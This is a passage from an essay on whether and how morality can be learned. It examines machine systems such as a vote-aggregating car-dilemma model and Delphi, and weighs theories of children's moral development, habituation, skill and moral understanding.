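In 2018 Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues used about 18 million of these choices, made by 1.3 million people, to build a system that votes on people's behalf. It describes each option by features, such as how many children would survive and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. From each person's choices, about 14 on average, it estimates how much weight that person gives each feature. An option's score is the sum of its features multiplied by their weights. The researchers assumed that people usually, but not always, choose the option they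 score higher. The system then averages everyone's weights and uses them to pick the highest-scoring option in a new dilemma. The researchers proved that many standard voting rules would pick the same option if people's choices followed the averaged weights.

Averaging voters' weights can still produce a choice that most of them would reject. Suppose three voters each give one point for every person spared. Two of them don't care who was crossing legally, but the third gives six extra points for sparing a law-abiding pedestrian. The car can spare either two jaywalkers or one law-abiding pedestrian. Two of the three voters would spare the jaywalkers. But the six extra points average to two across the three voters, so the law-abiding pedestrian scores 3 and the jaywalkers score 2, and the system spares the pedestrian.

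Such reversals seem to have been uncommon. When Noothigattu and colleagues compared the averaged model with a vote among the models of individual people, the two agreed in more than 90% of test cases. This score measures how faithfully the system summarises the website's visitors, but not whether they chose well or were even trying to.

Sivill doubts the second point because the website was presented as a game, and players may have become bored or may not have known that researchers would use their answers. Sivill turned to a German laboratory study in which 201 people completed a series of virtual-reality drives, choosing which lane to take when people blocked both. A model similar to the voting system predicted 82% of their choices. It assumed that individuals' weights cluster around a group norm in a bell curve. Sivill questions this assumption because, for example, hardly anyone would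 hold the average view in a society split into two camps.

### Delphi

Both approaches needed people to choose the features, whereas Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI released in October 2021, takes ordinary sentences as input. It labels "killing a bear" as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing one to please a child as wrong.

Jiang and colleagues trained Delphi on the Commonsense Norm Bank, 1.7 million moral judgements they assembled from existing datasets. About 87% of the examples come from one of these, Social Chemistry, for which paid online workers wrote rules of thumb about situations taken mostly from Reddit forums and an advice column. The rest include short stories with a moral and an immoral ending, simple everyday cases, and social media posts labelled for offensiveness. The number of separate judgements is much smaller than 1.7 million, because the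 team multiplied Social Chemistry's 292,000 rules of thumb by turning statements into questions, adding context and writing reversed versions.

The team started with an 11-billion-parameter language model already trained on common-sense questions, then trained it for about three days to produce the judgement paired with each example. Delphi outputs a label (good, bad, or discretionary, meaning up to the individual) and a short phrase such as "it's rude". It can also output agreement or disagreement with a moral statement.

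The team scored it on examples left out of training and compared it with GPT-3, a general language model from 2020:

| Test | Delphi | GPT-3 shown 30 examples | GPT-3 shown none | Always giving the commonest label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, discretionary or bad | 80.4% | 49.9% | 41.7% | 40.6% |
| Bad or not bad | 93.5% | 68.9% | 52.3% | 66.1% |
| Agree or disagree with a statement | 98.0% | 82.2% | 68.1% | 50.0% |
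| Judges accept the phrase about a situation | 91.2% | 83.9% | | |
| Judges accept the reply to a statement | 94.3% | 81.6% | | |

Delphi's headline accuracy of 92.8% is the average of the last two rows, where three online workers judged whether each answer was plausible, even if it differed from the one in the data. The 60.2% that Jiang and colleagues quote for GPT-3 is the average of its scores for "bad or not bad" and "agree or disagree", so the two numbers measure different things. Judges accepted 82.8% of GPT-3's answers after it had seen 30 examples, so the gap is 10 points instead of 33. Delphi's lead is much larger on the classification tests, but it had trained on over a million examples with the same labels and phrasing.

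Jiang, Hwang and colleagues added scores for newer models in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (January 2025). Without examples, GPT-3.5 reached 79.4% and GPT-4 79.5%. They conclude that general training does not fully equip language models to predict people's moral judgements. That is fair for those models, but GPT-4 came out in 2023 and is now far behind the best, so these scores don't show how well current models do.

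Some of Delphi's failures were obvious as soon as the public could try it. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that visitors easily got racist, sexist and pro-genocidal answers, and that the website added a disclaimer within days. Delphi rated spending $15 million on one's children's Christmas presents as okay but spending $15 billion as wasteful. It called becoming a robot "bad" and becoming a cyborg "acceptable", according to Nautilus' *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us. Now What?*. Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* quotes the team's admission that Delphi had trouble with possibly unlawful acts, such as running a red light because one is in a hurry.

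To test systematically for prejudice, the team also combined 38 human rights with 213 kinds of people, in sentences such as "poor people have the right to own property", and counted every disagreement as an error. Delphi made errors in 1.3% of the 8,094 cases overall, but in 6.1% of those about social and economic status. Changing "have the right" to "should have the right" reduced the overall rate to 0.2%. Delphi may therefore have treated some of the original sentences as descriptions of the world, although that would not explain the remaining errors. Its accuracy on customs was also uneven. It classified eating with the left hand in India as normal, although many people there find it offensive.

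Jiang and colleagues tried two remedies. First, they collected about 200,000 new judgements on questions that visitors had typed in, many about race and gender. Adding these to the training data cut errors about rights from 1.3% to 0.7%. The second remedy was a hybrid system that splits a sentence such as "mass genocide for greater good" into parts, paraphrases it and collects Delphi's verdicts on all the versions. It adds verdicts from ten moral rules, such as "do not kill", taken from the philosopher Bernard Gert. A solver then looks for a large set of verdicts that don't contradict one another, and the system takes the majority verdict among them. This raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points on difficult questions from the public, where examples were scarce, and lowered it by 2 points on the Norm Bank.

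### The dispute over Delphi

A month after Delphi's release, critics replied with *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021). In the conference paper that grew out of it, *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) argue that any system of this kind is "unsafe at any accuracy".

Some of Talat and colleagues' objections are about the data. Delphi labels drinking soy milk bad if you are allergic to soy, which is sensible but hardly a moral verdict. It returns the same answer, "you shouldn't", for a Mormon and a pregnant woman who want coffee, although the first question concerns religion and the second health. A short sentence also leaves out most of a situation, and they cite an experiment in which people resolved moral dilemmas differently in virtual reality than on paper. They doubt that anyone could specify a representative sample of moral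 situations, and without one, a high score is hard to interpret.

Jiang and colleagues deliberately included many kinds of norm because some psychologists argue that no coherent line separates moral norms from social conventions. This is a reasonable defence of including table manners, but not of including the soy milk example, because an allergy is neither a moral norm nor a social convention.

The main disagreement is about whether Delphi's answers describe moral opinion or tell people what to do. Its makers call it descriptive, meaning that it predicts what people would say. They compare it to a procedure the philosopher John Rawls proposed in 1951, which collects people's judgements about many cases and looks for the patterns behind them. Talat and colleagues reply that a machine's output of "it's wrong" is prescriptive, whatever its makers intend. They also see a contradiction in Delphi's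 training. A survey should record conflicting opinions, but a system that gives one verdict has to settle the conflict, and Delphi does so in a way that favours the prevailing view. Averaging people's guesses about the weight of an ox works because there is a correct weight to estimate. Talat and colleagues think it a mistake to treat morality the same way, since people work out their moral views by arguing.

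The critics seem right about how Delphi presents its answers. The answer "it's rude" does not describe people's opinions the way "most of the American workers we asked would call this rude" does. Jiang and colleagues also used Delphi to choose the next sentence for a story-writing program, and judges rated the resulting stories as kinder and fairer. That use is hard to call purely descriptive, because a prediction about people's opinions determines what a machine does.

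Jiang and colleagues defend the project's premise by citing research in law, anthropology and psychology that shows important similarities between people's moral systems, so there may be widely shared judgements to learn. They accept that Delphi mostly reflects the judgements of educated white Americans and say it is not ready to guide anyone's decisions. They also agree that learning from examples is not enough. Rawls later held that principles of justice should both correct common opinion and be corrected by it, and the hybrid system is a first attempt at this two-way correction.

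"Unsafe at any accuracy" goes too far if it means that no machine should contain a learned moral verdict. Talat and colleagues would prefer machines to be safe the way a car with seat belts is safe, without any grasp of ethics. That would suit many products, but the home-care assistant must either call the doctor or not, so its designers cannot avoid building in some answer. The critics' worry about accountability still applies, because if the answer came from thousands of anonymous workers, a patient who objected would have nobody to argue with.

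### Rewording the question

Testing a system with reworded cases can reveal mistakes even when nobody knows the right verdict. If two descriptions of an act have the same moral content, they deserve the same verdict, so a system that calls the act permissible under one description and impermissible under the other must be wrong at least once. If the verdict changes in 10% of cases, the system's error rate across both wordings is at least 5%. Passing the test proves less, since a system that called everything permissible would also pass.

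In an early study of this kind (2022), Joshua Albrecht, Ellie Kitanidis and Abraham Fetterman got language models to score better than people on a well-known set of everyday moral cases. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2026) recounts that these "superhuman" models also made basic moral errors that people rarely make, and that simple rewording that preserved the moral content could flip their verdicts. Kilov and colleagues take this to show that the models relied on patterns in language instead of moral understanding.

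The results show that wording influenced the verdicts, but they don't rule out other influences. People are also sensitive to wording. In a 1981 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between programmes for fighting a disease that threatened 600 lives. When one programme was described as saving 200 people, 72% chose it over a gamble. When the same programme was described as letting 400 die, only 22% did. It is more telling when a change in wording reverses a model's verdict but not people's. Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder reported such a case in 2025. Most of the language models they tested, which included GPT-4o, leaned towards answering "no" to moral dilemmas, so they could recommend opposite actions depending on whether the question was about acting or refraining. People did not show this bias.

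Newer tests often require more than a verdict. Kilov and colleagues had 590 people compare answers to 12 published dilemmas, along with the reasons given for them. None of the six models tested, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did significantly worse than members of the public, even though the researchers had picked the best human answer to each dilemma. The models may have seen these dilemmas in training. These models are also well behind the best models of late 2026, so neither their successes nor the earlier flips are a good guide to how often current models would change a verdict.

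### Unusual cases and hidden features

Delphi's score of 92.8% is solid evidence of how well it performs on sentences like those in the Norm Bank. The test examples were a random sample, large enough that chance would rarely have shifted the score by more than about two percentage points. Delphi had learned in the sense of approximating a function, because it came close to the judgements that a particular group of workers made about the kinds of situation they were shown.

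The public asked questions that people rarely ask on advice forums, such as whether genocide is acceptable if it creates jobs. Jiang and colleagues say that the Norm Bank had too few extreme trade-offs of this sort. A system can fail on every such case without its average score noticeably changing, as in the earlier example of the deadly drugs.

Simply collecting more examples is an inefficient remedy. In one of the team's experiments, a model trained on about 1,400 examples (0.1% of the training data) reached 86.9% accuracy, and the other 1.4 million added about six percentage points. Variety mattered more. A model trained on a mixture of simple situations ("speaking") and detailed ones ("speaking loudly in a library") scored 89.7%, while one trained on seven times as many simple situations scored 87.1%.

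A high score also doesn't show which features of a case produced the verdict. The team's best evidence comes from 259 situations built by adding or changing details. For instance, Delphi disapproved of mowing the lawn late at night, but not if you live in the middle of nowhere. It was right in 88.7% of the situations, compared with 75.4% for the better version of GPT-3. When a detail made people's judgement more or less favourable, Delphi's always moved in the same direction, though it matched the size of the change only 74.5% of the time. So Delphi responded to many of the details that matter to people, at least those its makers had thought to vary. To find out whether the home-care assistant was responding to the danger of a drug or to the colour of its box, its designers would have to put a dangerous drug in a white box and a harmless one in a blue box.

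## How people learn morality

Delphi trained on more than a million labelled judgements. Children hear far fewer, and a parent who shouts "stop that" often leaves it unclear what the child did wrong. Yet by about the age of three, children distinguish moral rules from conventional ones. They tend to say that a teacher's permission would make it fine to sit in the wrong place, but not to hit someone. Children seem to learn morality in both senses, since they get better at living with other people and their verdicts come closer to those of the adults around them. But some philosophers and psychologists think that children are born with the basic structure of morality rather than learning it.

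### The poverty of the moral stimulus

The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that the sentences children hear are compatible with many different grammars, so children could not all arrive at the right one unless part of grammar were innate. This is the argument from the poverty of the stimulus. Susan Dwyer and John Mikhail make the same argument about morality. They argue that children acquire some moral knowledge without getting the evidence they would need to learn it from experience, so at least part of that knowledge must be innate.

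Dwyer's example is the distinction between moral and conventional rules. Parents forbid both hitting and eating with one's fingers, often in the same tone of voice, and rarely explain that only the second rule depends on what people have agreed. Prinz (2007), in *Is Morality Innate*, replies that parents do mark the difference. They tend to respond forcefully to hitting and talk about the victim, but respond to bad manners by explaining how people are expected to behave.

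Mikhail relies more on the trolley problem. In one case, Switch, a runaway trolley will kill five workers unless someone diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In another, Footbridge, the only way to save the five is to push a large man off a bridge so that his body stops the trolley. Most people would divert the trolley but not push the man. Mikhail, Sorrentino and Spelke (1998), in *Toward a Universal Moral Grammar*, asked 125 adults whether various actions were permissible, including some in cases like these. The adults gave very similar verdicts but justified them with widely varying principles, none of which explained the verdicts. Since people can't state the principles behind their verdicts, Mikhail and colleagues infer that nobody teaches these principles explicitly, and propose that the principles develop from an innate faculty.

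The first inference is sound, but the second needs more support. People can learn a rule without being told it, as Guarini's network did from cases of killing and letting die, and these adults, aged 18 to 60, had had plenty of time to learn.

In *Universal moral grammar* (2007), Mikhail suggests that people unconsciously apply two rules that lawyers would recognise. One prohibits intentional battery, roughly, harmful contact the victim has not agreed to. The other is the principle of double effect, which can permit harm as a side effect of doing enough good, but not as the means of doing it. In Switch, the one worker's death is a side effect, since the five would survive even if he were not there. In Footbridge, the man's body is the means of saving them. Mikhail says none of the evidence for an innate moral faculty is conclusive, but together it offers at least modest support.

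Studies of young children would be better evidence, but their findings differ. Cushman, Sheketoff and colleagues (2013) cite several studies in which children as young as three took intentions into account when the stories were carefully designed. Their own study found that children's judgements shift from outcomes towards intentions between the ages of four and eight. Margoni and Surian (2016), in *Explaining the U-Shaped Development of Intent-Based Moral Judgments*, add that infants seem sensitive to intentions that preschoolers then neglect. A nativist can say that children have the concept from the start, but that preschoolers have trouble using it when they also have to follow a story and answer questions about it. But much depends on how to interpret infants' behaviour. In a 2007 experiment, most babies reached for a puppet that had helped another puppet rather than one that had hindered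 it. When dozens of laboratories repeated the experiment together, only about half the babies chose the helper.

Chandra Sripada has objected that children hear simple commands such as "share your toys" often enough to learn them. In *The Poverty of the Moral Stimulus*, Mikhail replies that this mistakes what children have to learn, because even young children's moral knowledge resembles a legal code, with abstract ideas about crime, contracts and liability for accidents. If he is right, it would be remarkable for children to learn all this from a few reprimands. But the more complicated the knowledge he attributes to young children, the more evidence he needs that they have it.

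Everyone in this dispute agrees that children start with some inductive bias, since without one they could learn nothing. They disagree about whether the bias is specifically moral. *The Linguistic Analogy* (2010), by Dwyer, Bryce Huebner and Marc Hauser, proposes that a small set of implicit rules underlies people's apparently unlimited capacity to judge new cases. The alternative is that children learn about morality with the same abilities they use to learn about everything else.

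### Learning by predicting people

Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, defends this alternative, first arguing that the stimulus is not so poor. Infants spend many months watching people before anyone gives them much instruction. They form expectations, pay more attention when surprised, and revise those expectations. Because the people around them are the most important part of their environment, infants have good reason to learn what those people want and intend. By nine months they can infer someone's goal from their actions, and a few months later they can connect the goal with the means.

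Much of what an infant needs to know to predict people's behaviour is also morally relevant. If a man knocks over a cup, it helps to know whether he meant to. If he did, he may do it again, and he may be hostile. If he didn't, he may just be clumsy, and so a poor person to learn from. To predict well, the infant must also represent what other people want and believe, even when it differs from her own view. Railton compares this to how foraging animals build maps of their surroundings that don't depend on where they are. A child with such a map of her social world can tell that something is bad for someone else even if it makes no difference to her.

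This account explains well how children could learn to recognise harm, deceit and ill will, but less well why they should object to them, since a swindler also has to predict what people believe and what will hurt them. Railton answers that infants start out trusting and cooperative. An infant who refused to rely on anyone not yet proven reliable would never get the experience she needs to tell whom to trust, so it is better to trust first and become more selective later. In their second year, children spontaneously help a stranger who has failed at a task, without being promised a reward. By three or four, children in many cultures resist an authority's rule if they think it harmful or unfair.

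So Railton still assumes some innate structure. He replaces innate moral rules with curiosity, default trust and a readiness to cooperate, and attributes the rest to general learning. This seems more plausible than children being born with a complete moral code or indifferent to everyone. But these starting points don't guarantee a good result. Railton acknowledges that children also come to prefer familiar people and, later, members of their own group.

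Railton supports this account with brain imaging. The main network involved in moral judgement also handles memory, imagining possible futures and working out what others are thinking. Researchers had once expected to find a region specialised for moral judgement. The finding fits the idea that people learn morality through general learning, although innate moral principles could also operate through a general network.

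Railton also polled students in his ethics lectures about two new trolley cases. In Beckon, you can save the five workers by beckoning to a large man, who will step onto the track and stop the trolley with his body. In Wave, you can wave the five off the track, but another worker will see you and step into the trolley's path. About 60 to 70% of students said you should not beckon, while 70 to 90% said you should wave. Most said they would trust a roommate less for beckoning but not for waving. Railton suggests that people judge an act partly by imagining what sort of person would do it.

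McHugh, Francis and colleagues (2024), in *To beckon or not to beckon*, noticed that these cases differ in more than the gesture. The man in Beckon dies as a means of saving the others, while the worker in Wave dies as a side effect. They wrote two more versions, in which waving kills someone as a means and beckoning kills someone as a side effect, and gave all four to 305 students. Whether the death was a means or a side effect made a large difference to the students' choices, but the gesture made none. In a second study, with over 2,000 people and a wider range of dilemmas, about 79% would act when the death was a side effect and required no physical force. That share fell by 24 percentage points if the death was a means, and by 12 if it was a side effect that required force.

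These results fit Mikhail's principle of double effect well, but they don't show that it is innate. They are also consistent with Railton's explanation, because people who trusted someone less for acting were less willing to act themselves. McHugh and colleagues note that their design can't show whether the distrust causes the verdict or follows from it.

### Inferring a rule from a few violations

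In *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (2016), Shaun Nichols and colleagues use Bayesian inference to explain more exactly how a child could learn to distinguish between doing harm and allowing it. A Bayesian learner starts with odds for one hypothesis over another, then multiplies them by how many times more likely the evidence is under the first than under the second.

Suppose a trainee in a care home hears that there is a rule about residents' medicines, but nobody tells her what it is. It might be a narrow rule that forbids four kinds of act: hiding a resident's pills, throwing them away, giving them to somebody else, and telling the resident that she has already taken them. Or it might be a wide rule that also forbids four ways of letting a resident miss a dose, such as not waking her or not picking up a pill she has dropped. The trainee then hears about three violations, all of which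 the narrow rule forbids.

If every kind of violation is equally likely, the narrow rule gives each of these examples a probability of 1/4 and the wide rule gives it 1/8. For three independent examples, the probabilities are 1/64 and 1/512, so the evidence favours the narrow rule by

(8/4)³ = 8 to 1

Both rules fit all three examples, but if the wide rule were correct, it would be a suspicious coincidence that nobody had been in trouble for an omission. This reasoning is called the size principle because it favours the smallest hypothesis that fits the examples. If the trainee had first thought the wide rule four times as likely as the narrow one, she would now think the narrow one twice as likely as the wide one. A single reprimand for an omission would rule out the narrow rule.

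To test whether people reason like this, Nichols and colleagues showed adults examples of people breaking an unfamiliar rule and asked whether new cases broke it too. *Learning social rules* (2016), a blog post about the research, explains that when every example described someone causing an outcome, the adults applied the rule to others who caused similar outcomes but not to those who failed to prevent one.

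*Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules* (Ayars and Nichols, 2017) reports that people needed only one example to infer that a rule was act-based. The size principle alone cannot explain this, since with rules of these sizes a single example favours the narrow, act-based rule by only 2 to 1. People must therefore have expected the rule to concern acts before they saw any evidence. Ayars and Nichols suggest that people learned this expectation from the rules they had already met, most of which prohibit acts, though a nativist could say that it is innate. A learned expectation about a whole class of rules is called an overhypothesis. In *Rational rules*, Nichols uses similar statistical reasoning to explain other parts of morality, such as the belief that whatever is not forbidden is permitted.

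The calculation assumes that the trainee hears about a random sample of violations. But supervisors notice someone hiding a pill more easily than someone failing to pick up a dropped one. If they only catch acts, three reprimands for acts are equally likely under either rule, so they don't change the odds. A child who ignored this would conclude too confidently that omissions don't matter.

The theory also assumes that the learner can already think of both rules, and so can tell causing from allowing. Railton's predictive learner might have acquired that distinction from experience, while Mikhail would say it is part of what needs explaining. The experiments show that adults can choose efficiently between two simple rules, but they provide less evidence about how a child could learn something like a legal code.

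If these researchers are right, rule learning is a clear case of learning as approximation, because the learner uses examples to find the rule that her community follows. She may reason perfectly and still learn a bad rule. For example, if every reprimand she hears about is for harm to her own group, the size principle favours a rule that protects nobody else.

### Learning from how things turn out

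People also learn from what happens after they act. In 2023, Maximilian Maier and colleagues reported experiments in which people faced 13 moral dilemmas. Each dilemma set a moral rule against cost-benefit reasoning, which means choosing whatever seems likely to do the most good overall. Participants saw the outcome after each choice. For one group, following the rules generally led to bad outcomes and cost-benefit reasoning led to good ones. For the other group, it was the reverse.

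Both groups came to rely more on whichever approach had worked. The change also showed up in their answers to a separate questionnaire about utilitarian views, so they had probably learned more than which button to press. This is learning in the sense of improving at a task, with performance measured by how good the outcomes were.

But the experimenters had decided in advance which approach would work. The two groups moved in opposite directions, each responding sensibly to its own experience. Outside the laboratory, luck can determine which approach seems to work. A nurse who tells a confused patient that her tablets are vitamins may find that the patient takes them calmly every evening, and so grow more comfortable with lying. She does not see what the patient's daughter would think if she found out. Even if the nurse saw every consequence, she could not learn from them how much the lie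 itself mattered.

Feedback can teach people rules with no moral basis. In *Moral decision-making ‘on the fly’* (2025), researchers told participants that kidnappers would kill one of two groups of hostages, and asked which group they would save. Each group appeared as a die with silhouettes of people inside its spots. Both groups always had the same number of people, but the feedback counted the die with more spots as correct for some participants and the die with fewer spots as correct for others. After 30 rounds of feedback, participants kept following their rule for another 20 rounds without feedback.

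The participants may have learned a moral rule, or only what the researchers wanted to hear. In a second experiment, the groups differed in size, and when the rule favoured the smaller group, people preferred to save the larger one. So the feedback determined their choice when they had no reason to prefer either group, but it did not override their concern for the number of lives.

### Learning what to enjoy

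Aristotle thought that people become just by doing just acts and brave by doing brave ones. But someone might return borrowed money a thousand times only to avoid trouble, so how practice could make a person just is not obvious. In his essay "Aristotle on Learning to Be Good" (1980), the classicist Myles Burnyeat explains that practice changes what people enjoy and care about. Nobody can learn what is enjoyable about skiing from a description, and a beginner who keeps falling over may not believe that anything is. She has to ski for a while, preferably with a good teacher, before she can enjoy it.

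On Burnyeat's reading, the learner first accepts from others *that* certain acts are fine or shameful, and only later understands *why*. Shame helps her in the meantime, because a young person who avoids an act because it is disgraceful, and not just because she might be punished, already cares a little about the right things. Suppose the trainee's supervisor tells her always to ask why a resident is refusing before reminding the resident again. At first this is a tedious extra step. After some months she enjoys being someone the residents confide in, and it bothers her when she has rushed one of them. Because the residents' fear now matters to her, she notices a frightened look she would have missed before.

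If Burnyeat is right, moral learning involves feelings as well as judgements. Prinz offers some evidence from psychopaths, who lack certain emotions and, according to a 1995 study, fail to distinguish moral from conventional rules. But a 2012 study by Eyal Aharoni and colleagues weakens this evidence. They told prison inmates how many of the acts on a list were moral violations, and those with higher overall psychopathy scores sorted the list about as well as the others. Emotion may therefore matter less for knowing which acts people call wrong than for being bothered by them.

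Habituation also depends heavily on who does the teaching. A child in a slave-owning family could learn to believe that slavery was natural, to take pride in running an orderly plantation, and to feel ashamed of treating a slave as an equal. Her upbringing would have worked as Burnyeat describes. Aristotle didn't expect argument to change people like her, since he addressed his lectures to those who had already been well brought up.

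### Virtue as a practical skill

The philosopher Julia Annas gives reasoning a larger part from the start. In *Intelligent Virtue* (2011), she compares virtue with practical skills such as playing the piano, and distinguishes skill from routine. Someone who drives to work the same way every day eventually does it without thinking, but doesn't get better at it. An expert pianist also plays without working out each movement, but she keeps responding to the music and trying to improve. Annas thinks that a learner has to understand what she is copying. A piano student who imitates her teacher without understanding the playing will copy the mannerisms too, and a trainee who has only memorised her supervisor's soothing phrases will use them even when a resident wants a straight answer. Eventually the learner should be able to work things out for herself and even criticise her teacher.

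Annas also expects an expert to be able to explain what she does. Matt Stichter, who shares her view that virtue is a skill, objects that many experts can't. The adults whom Mikhail and colleagues questioned couldn't explain their verdicts either. Annas could reply that an explanation doesn't have to be a general principle. A nurse who says "she wasn't confused, she was scared of choking" has given a good reason for not calling the doctor.

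Aristotle himself saw a more serious difficulty, which is that people can keep a skill without caring whether they use it, but they can't keep a virtue that way. A pianist who plays a wrong note on purpose, perhaps to make a student laugh, is no worse a pianist, but a nurse who is cruel on purpose is not a kind person. Annas accepts that virtue, unlike ordinary skills, requires a commitment to what is good. The comparison with skill therefore explains how people get better at acting on that commitment, but not how they come to have it.

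Skills also need good feedback. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded in 2009 that people can trust an expert's intuitions only if the expert works in a fairly regular environment and has had the chance to learn its regularities. A pianist hears a wrong note at once, but a nurse may never find out that a resident felt humiliated, especially if the resident is too polite or too dependent on her to say so. This suggests that people acquire moral skill unevenly, and that they learn more where the people they affect are free to complain.

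### When the standard changes

Under Mitchell's definition, learning means doing better by some performance measure. The trainee may at first have judged an evening by whether everybody took their pills by nine. A year later she thinks it matters more that nobody felt pushed, and she finishes at half past nine. She now does worse by her first measure, but most people would say that she has learned something, including that the first measure was a poor one.

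Approximation has a similar difficulty. At first the trainee tries to give the same verdicts as her supervisor. Later she decides that the supervisor is too quick to call the doctor, and their verdicts agree less often. She has stopped learning if her target is the supervisor's verdicts, but if her target is the right verdict, she may be getting closer to it. She can't find out whether she is by comparing her verdicts with her supervisor's.

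One could try to fit these changes into the two senses by adding another level, at which the trainee's concerns are a reward function that she revises. Inverse reinforcement learning already treats rewards as something a machine can learn, but the machine counts as doing better when it explains somebody's behaviour more accurately. The trainee has a different aim, because she thinks her supervisor has been getting something wrong, and she minds because the residents have to live with it.

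## What learning morality requires beyond correct outputs

A trainee who matched all her supervisor's verdicts but did not care what happened to the residents would still have something to learn. Some researchers think machines miss something essential even when they learn arithmetic. In 2018 Selmer Bringsjord, Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu, Shreya Banerjee and John Hummel argued that what computer scientists call machine learning is not real learning.

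### A standard from mathematics

Their example, which Information Age retells, is a student who comes home from school and says she has learned the factorial function. This multiplies a whole number by all the smaller ones, so 5! = 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120. Her parent asks whether she has really learned it and tests her. Kodelja (2019), in *Is Machine Learning Real Learning?*, quotes the conditions she would have to meet. Someone has really learned a function f on the whole numbers only if she

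- understands the formal definition of f,
- can produce f(x) for every x, and
- can prove that these answers are correct.

The student knows that 1! = 1 and that n! = n × (n − 1)! for larger numbers, so with enough time and paper she can work out any factorial. She can also prove that 6! = 720, using the facts that 6! = 6 × 5! and 5! = 120.

A neural network normally gets only examples. Suppose it has seen the factorials of 1 to 5. The function

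n! + (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)(n − 5)

fits all five perfectly, but its value for 6 is 840. With a suitable inductive bias the network might come close to 720 anyway, but it has no definition of the function and can't prove any of its answers. Bringsjord and his co-authors conclude that it has not learned the function. By their standard, learning as approximation isn't real learning. They reach the same conclusion about symbolic, genetic and probabilistic methods, and about conditioning and several other kinds of learning that psychologists study.

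Some later theories are nearly as strict. Kim and Kang (2024), in *A Theory of Machine Learning*, hold that a machine learns a function when it successfully computes that function, and that getting ever closer to the true probabilities is not learning them. *Machine Learning Beyond Statistical Consistency for Hybrid AI* (2026) requires the machine to properly derive each output.

Kodelja replies that Bringsjord and his co-authors have described the highest form of human learning, and that lower forms are still learning. One version of the draughts program that Arthur Samuel wrote in the 1950s learned by rote, storing the positions it met along with their scores. It soon imitated expert openings but remained poor in the middle of the game. A child who memorises her multiplication tables learns in much the same way, and hardly anyone denies that animals learn. Kodelja seems right about the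 word "learning", but that doesn't settle whether someone could learn morality by rote.

### What remains of the demand for proof

If learning morality required meeting the three conditions, nobody would ever have learned it. Philosophers have no agreed definition of wrongness, let alone a formal one, and nobody gives the right verdict in every case. The adults whom Mikhail and colleagues questioned about runaway trolleys could not state the principles behind their verdicts, so they could hardly have proved the verdicts correct.

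Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Ex Nihilo*, set a more reasonable standard, under which a learner must prove its answers "or at least justify" them by rigorous argument. Learning must also produce knowledge, which they define as a true belief whose justification the learner can express. Their example is a dinner guest who notices tiny bubbles in his glass and a French name on the bottle, and reasons that he is drinking Champagne. A nurse could meet this standard by explaining that her patient was not confused but afraid of choking.

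However, a justified belief can be true by luck. In Edmund Gettier's example, Smith has strong evidence that Jones owns a Ford, and infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. Jones doesn't own a Ford, but by coincidence Brown is in Barcelona. Bringsjord and colleagues answer that Smith's belief is knowledge, though only at the lowest of six levels of strength. The home-care assistant that relies on blue boxes is in a similar position, if it has beliefs at all. Thousands of records support its rule, and it is right about tonight's drug, but only because the pharmacy happens to pack dangerous drugs in blue. An account that treats this as even weak knowledge does not explain what the assistant is missing.

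In the same paper, Bringsjord and colleagues say that deep learning provides no proofs or formal arguments to certify that a machine has learned something. That claim is now out of date. Anthropic (November 2026), in "Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2", describes the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which the company had published that September. Dozens of AI agents wrote it in 11 days under one researcher. Proving that 6! = 720 is trivial by comparison. The third condition only requires the learner to produce a proof, and the agents found this one, even if the rigour came from a proof checker that nobody trained.

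The argument's distinction between giving right answers and being able to show that they are right is still useful. A network that outputs only verdicts can't show that they are right, however accurate it is. But a proof checker would help little with morality, because it checks the steps of an argument and not its premises. From the premises that the assistant should report every dangerous missed dose and that this one is dangerous, it would accept the conclusion that the assistant should report it. It would also accept the opposite conclusion from the premise that the assistant should never report anything.

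The condition about understanding the definition may also be easier for a network to meet than it seems. In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) proposes that a system understands something if it has an adequate internal model that tracks real regularities, is stably connected to the thing being modelled, and supports reliable predictions. Freeborn argues that deep learning systems often achieve this, but their understanding is "fractured" because it doesn't line up neatly with human concepts and does little to unify what the system knows. An assistant could therefore understand a good deal about dangerous refusals without containing anything that neatly matches "danger".

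### Understanding why an act is right

It seems fine to ask a friend whether animals can suffer and believe her answer. It seems odder to ask her whether eating meat is permissible and simply act on what she says. In *Moral Testimony*, Hills (2013) considers the explanation that this is odd because you should use your own moral understanding.

Hills distinguishes understanding from knowledge. Suppose a reliable supervisor tells the trainee that she must report missed heart pills because missing them is dangerous. The trainee may now know that she should report them, and even know why. To understand why, according to Hills, she must also be able to follow someone else's explanation, explain the matter in her own words, draw the right conclusion from the reason, and do the same in similar cases. If she hears that missing a new blood thinner is just as dangerous, she should see for herself that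 she must report that too. She should also see that the reason no longer applies if she learns that a certain heart pill is harmless to miss.

The best argument for requiring understanding is that a person who only defers to others isn't responding to what makes the act right. She also has nothing to go on when her adviser is absent or wrong. Altepeter, in *Becoming One's Own Moral Compass*, connects Hills's view with Aristotle's comparison of a virtuous person, who is herself a measure of what is right, to a carpenter's rule. An assistant that learns from labels is at the opposite extreme, because for each of 500 refusals the nurse tells it what to do without giving a reason.

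Paulina Sliwa replies in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* that moral understanding is just the ability to know right from wrong. She thinks Hills's list of abilities is too narrow, partly because it can't account for the importance of first-hand experience. A nurse who was once badgered about pills when she was ill may recognise badgering sooner than her colleagues, even if she can't explain what is wrong with it any better than they can.

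Another reply is that some testimony can provide moral understanding. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* argues that this can happen when the listener cooperates with the speaker instead of deferring to them. A trainee who asks her supervisor why, and argues when the answer seems wrong, learns from what she hears without simply deferring. Designers could partly copy this by giving a machine explanations and objections along with the labels.

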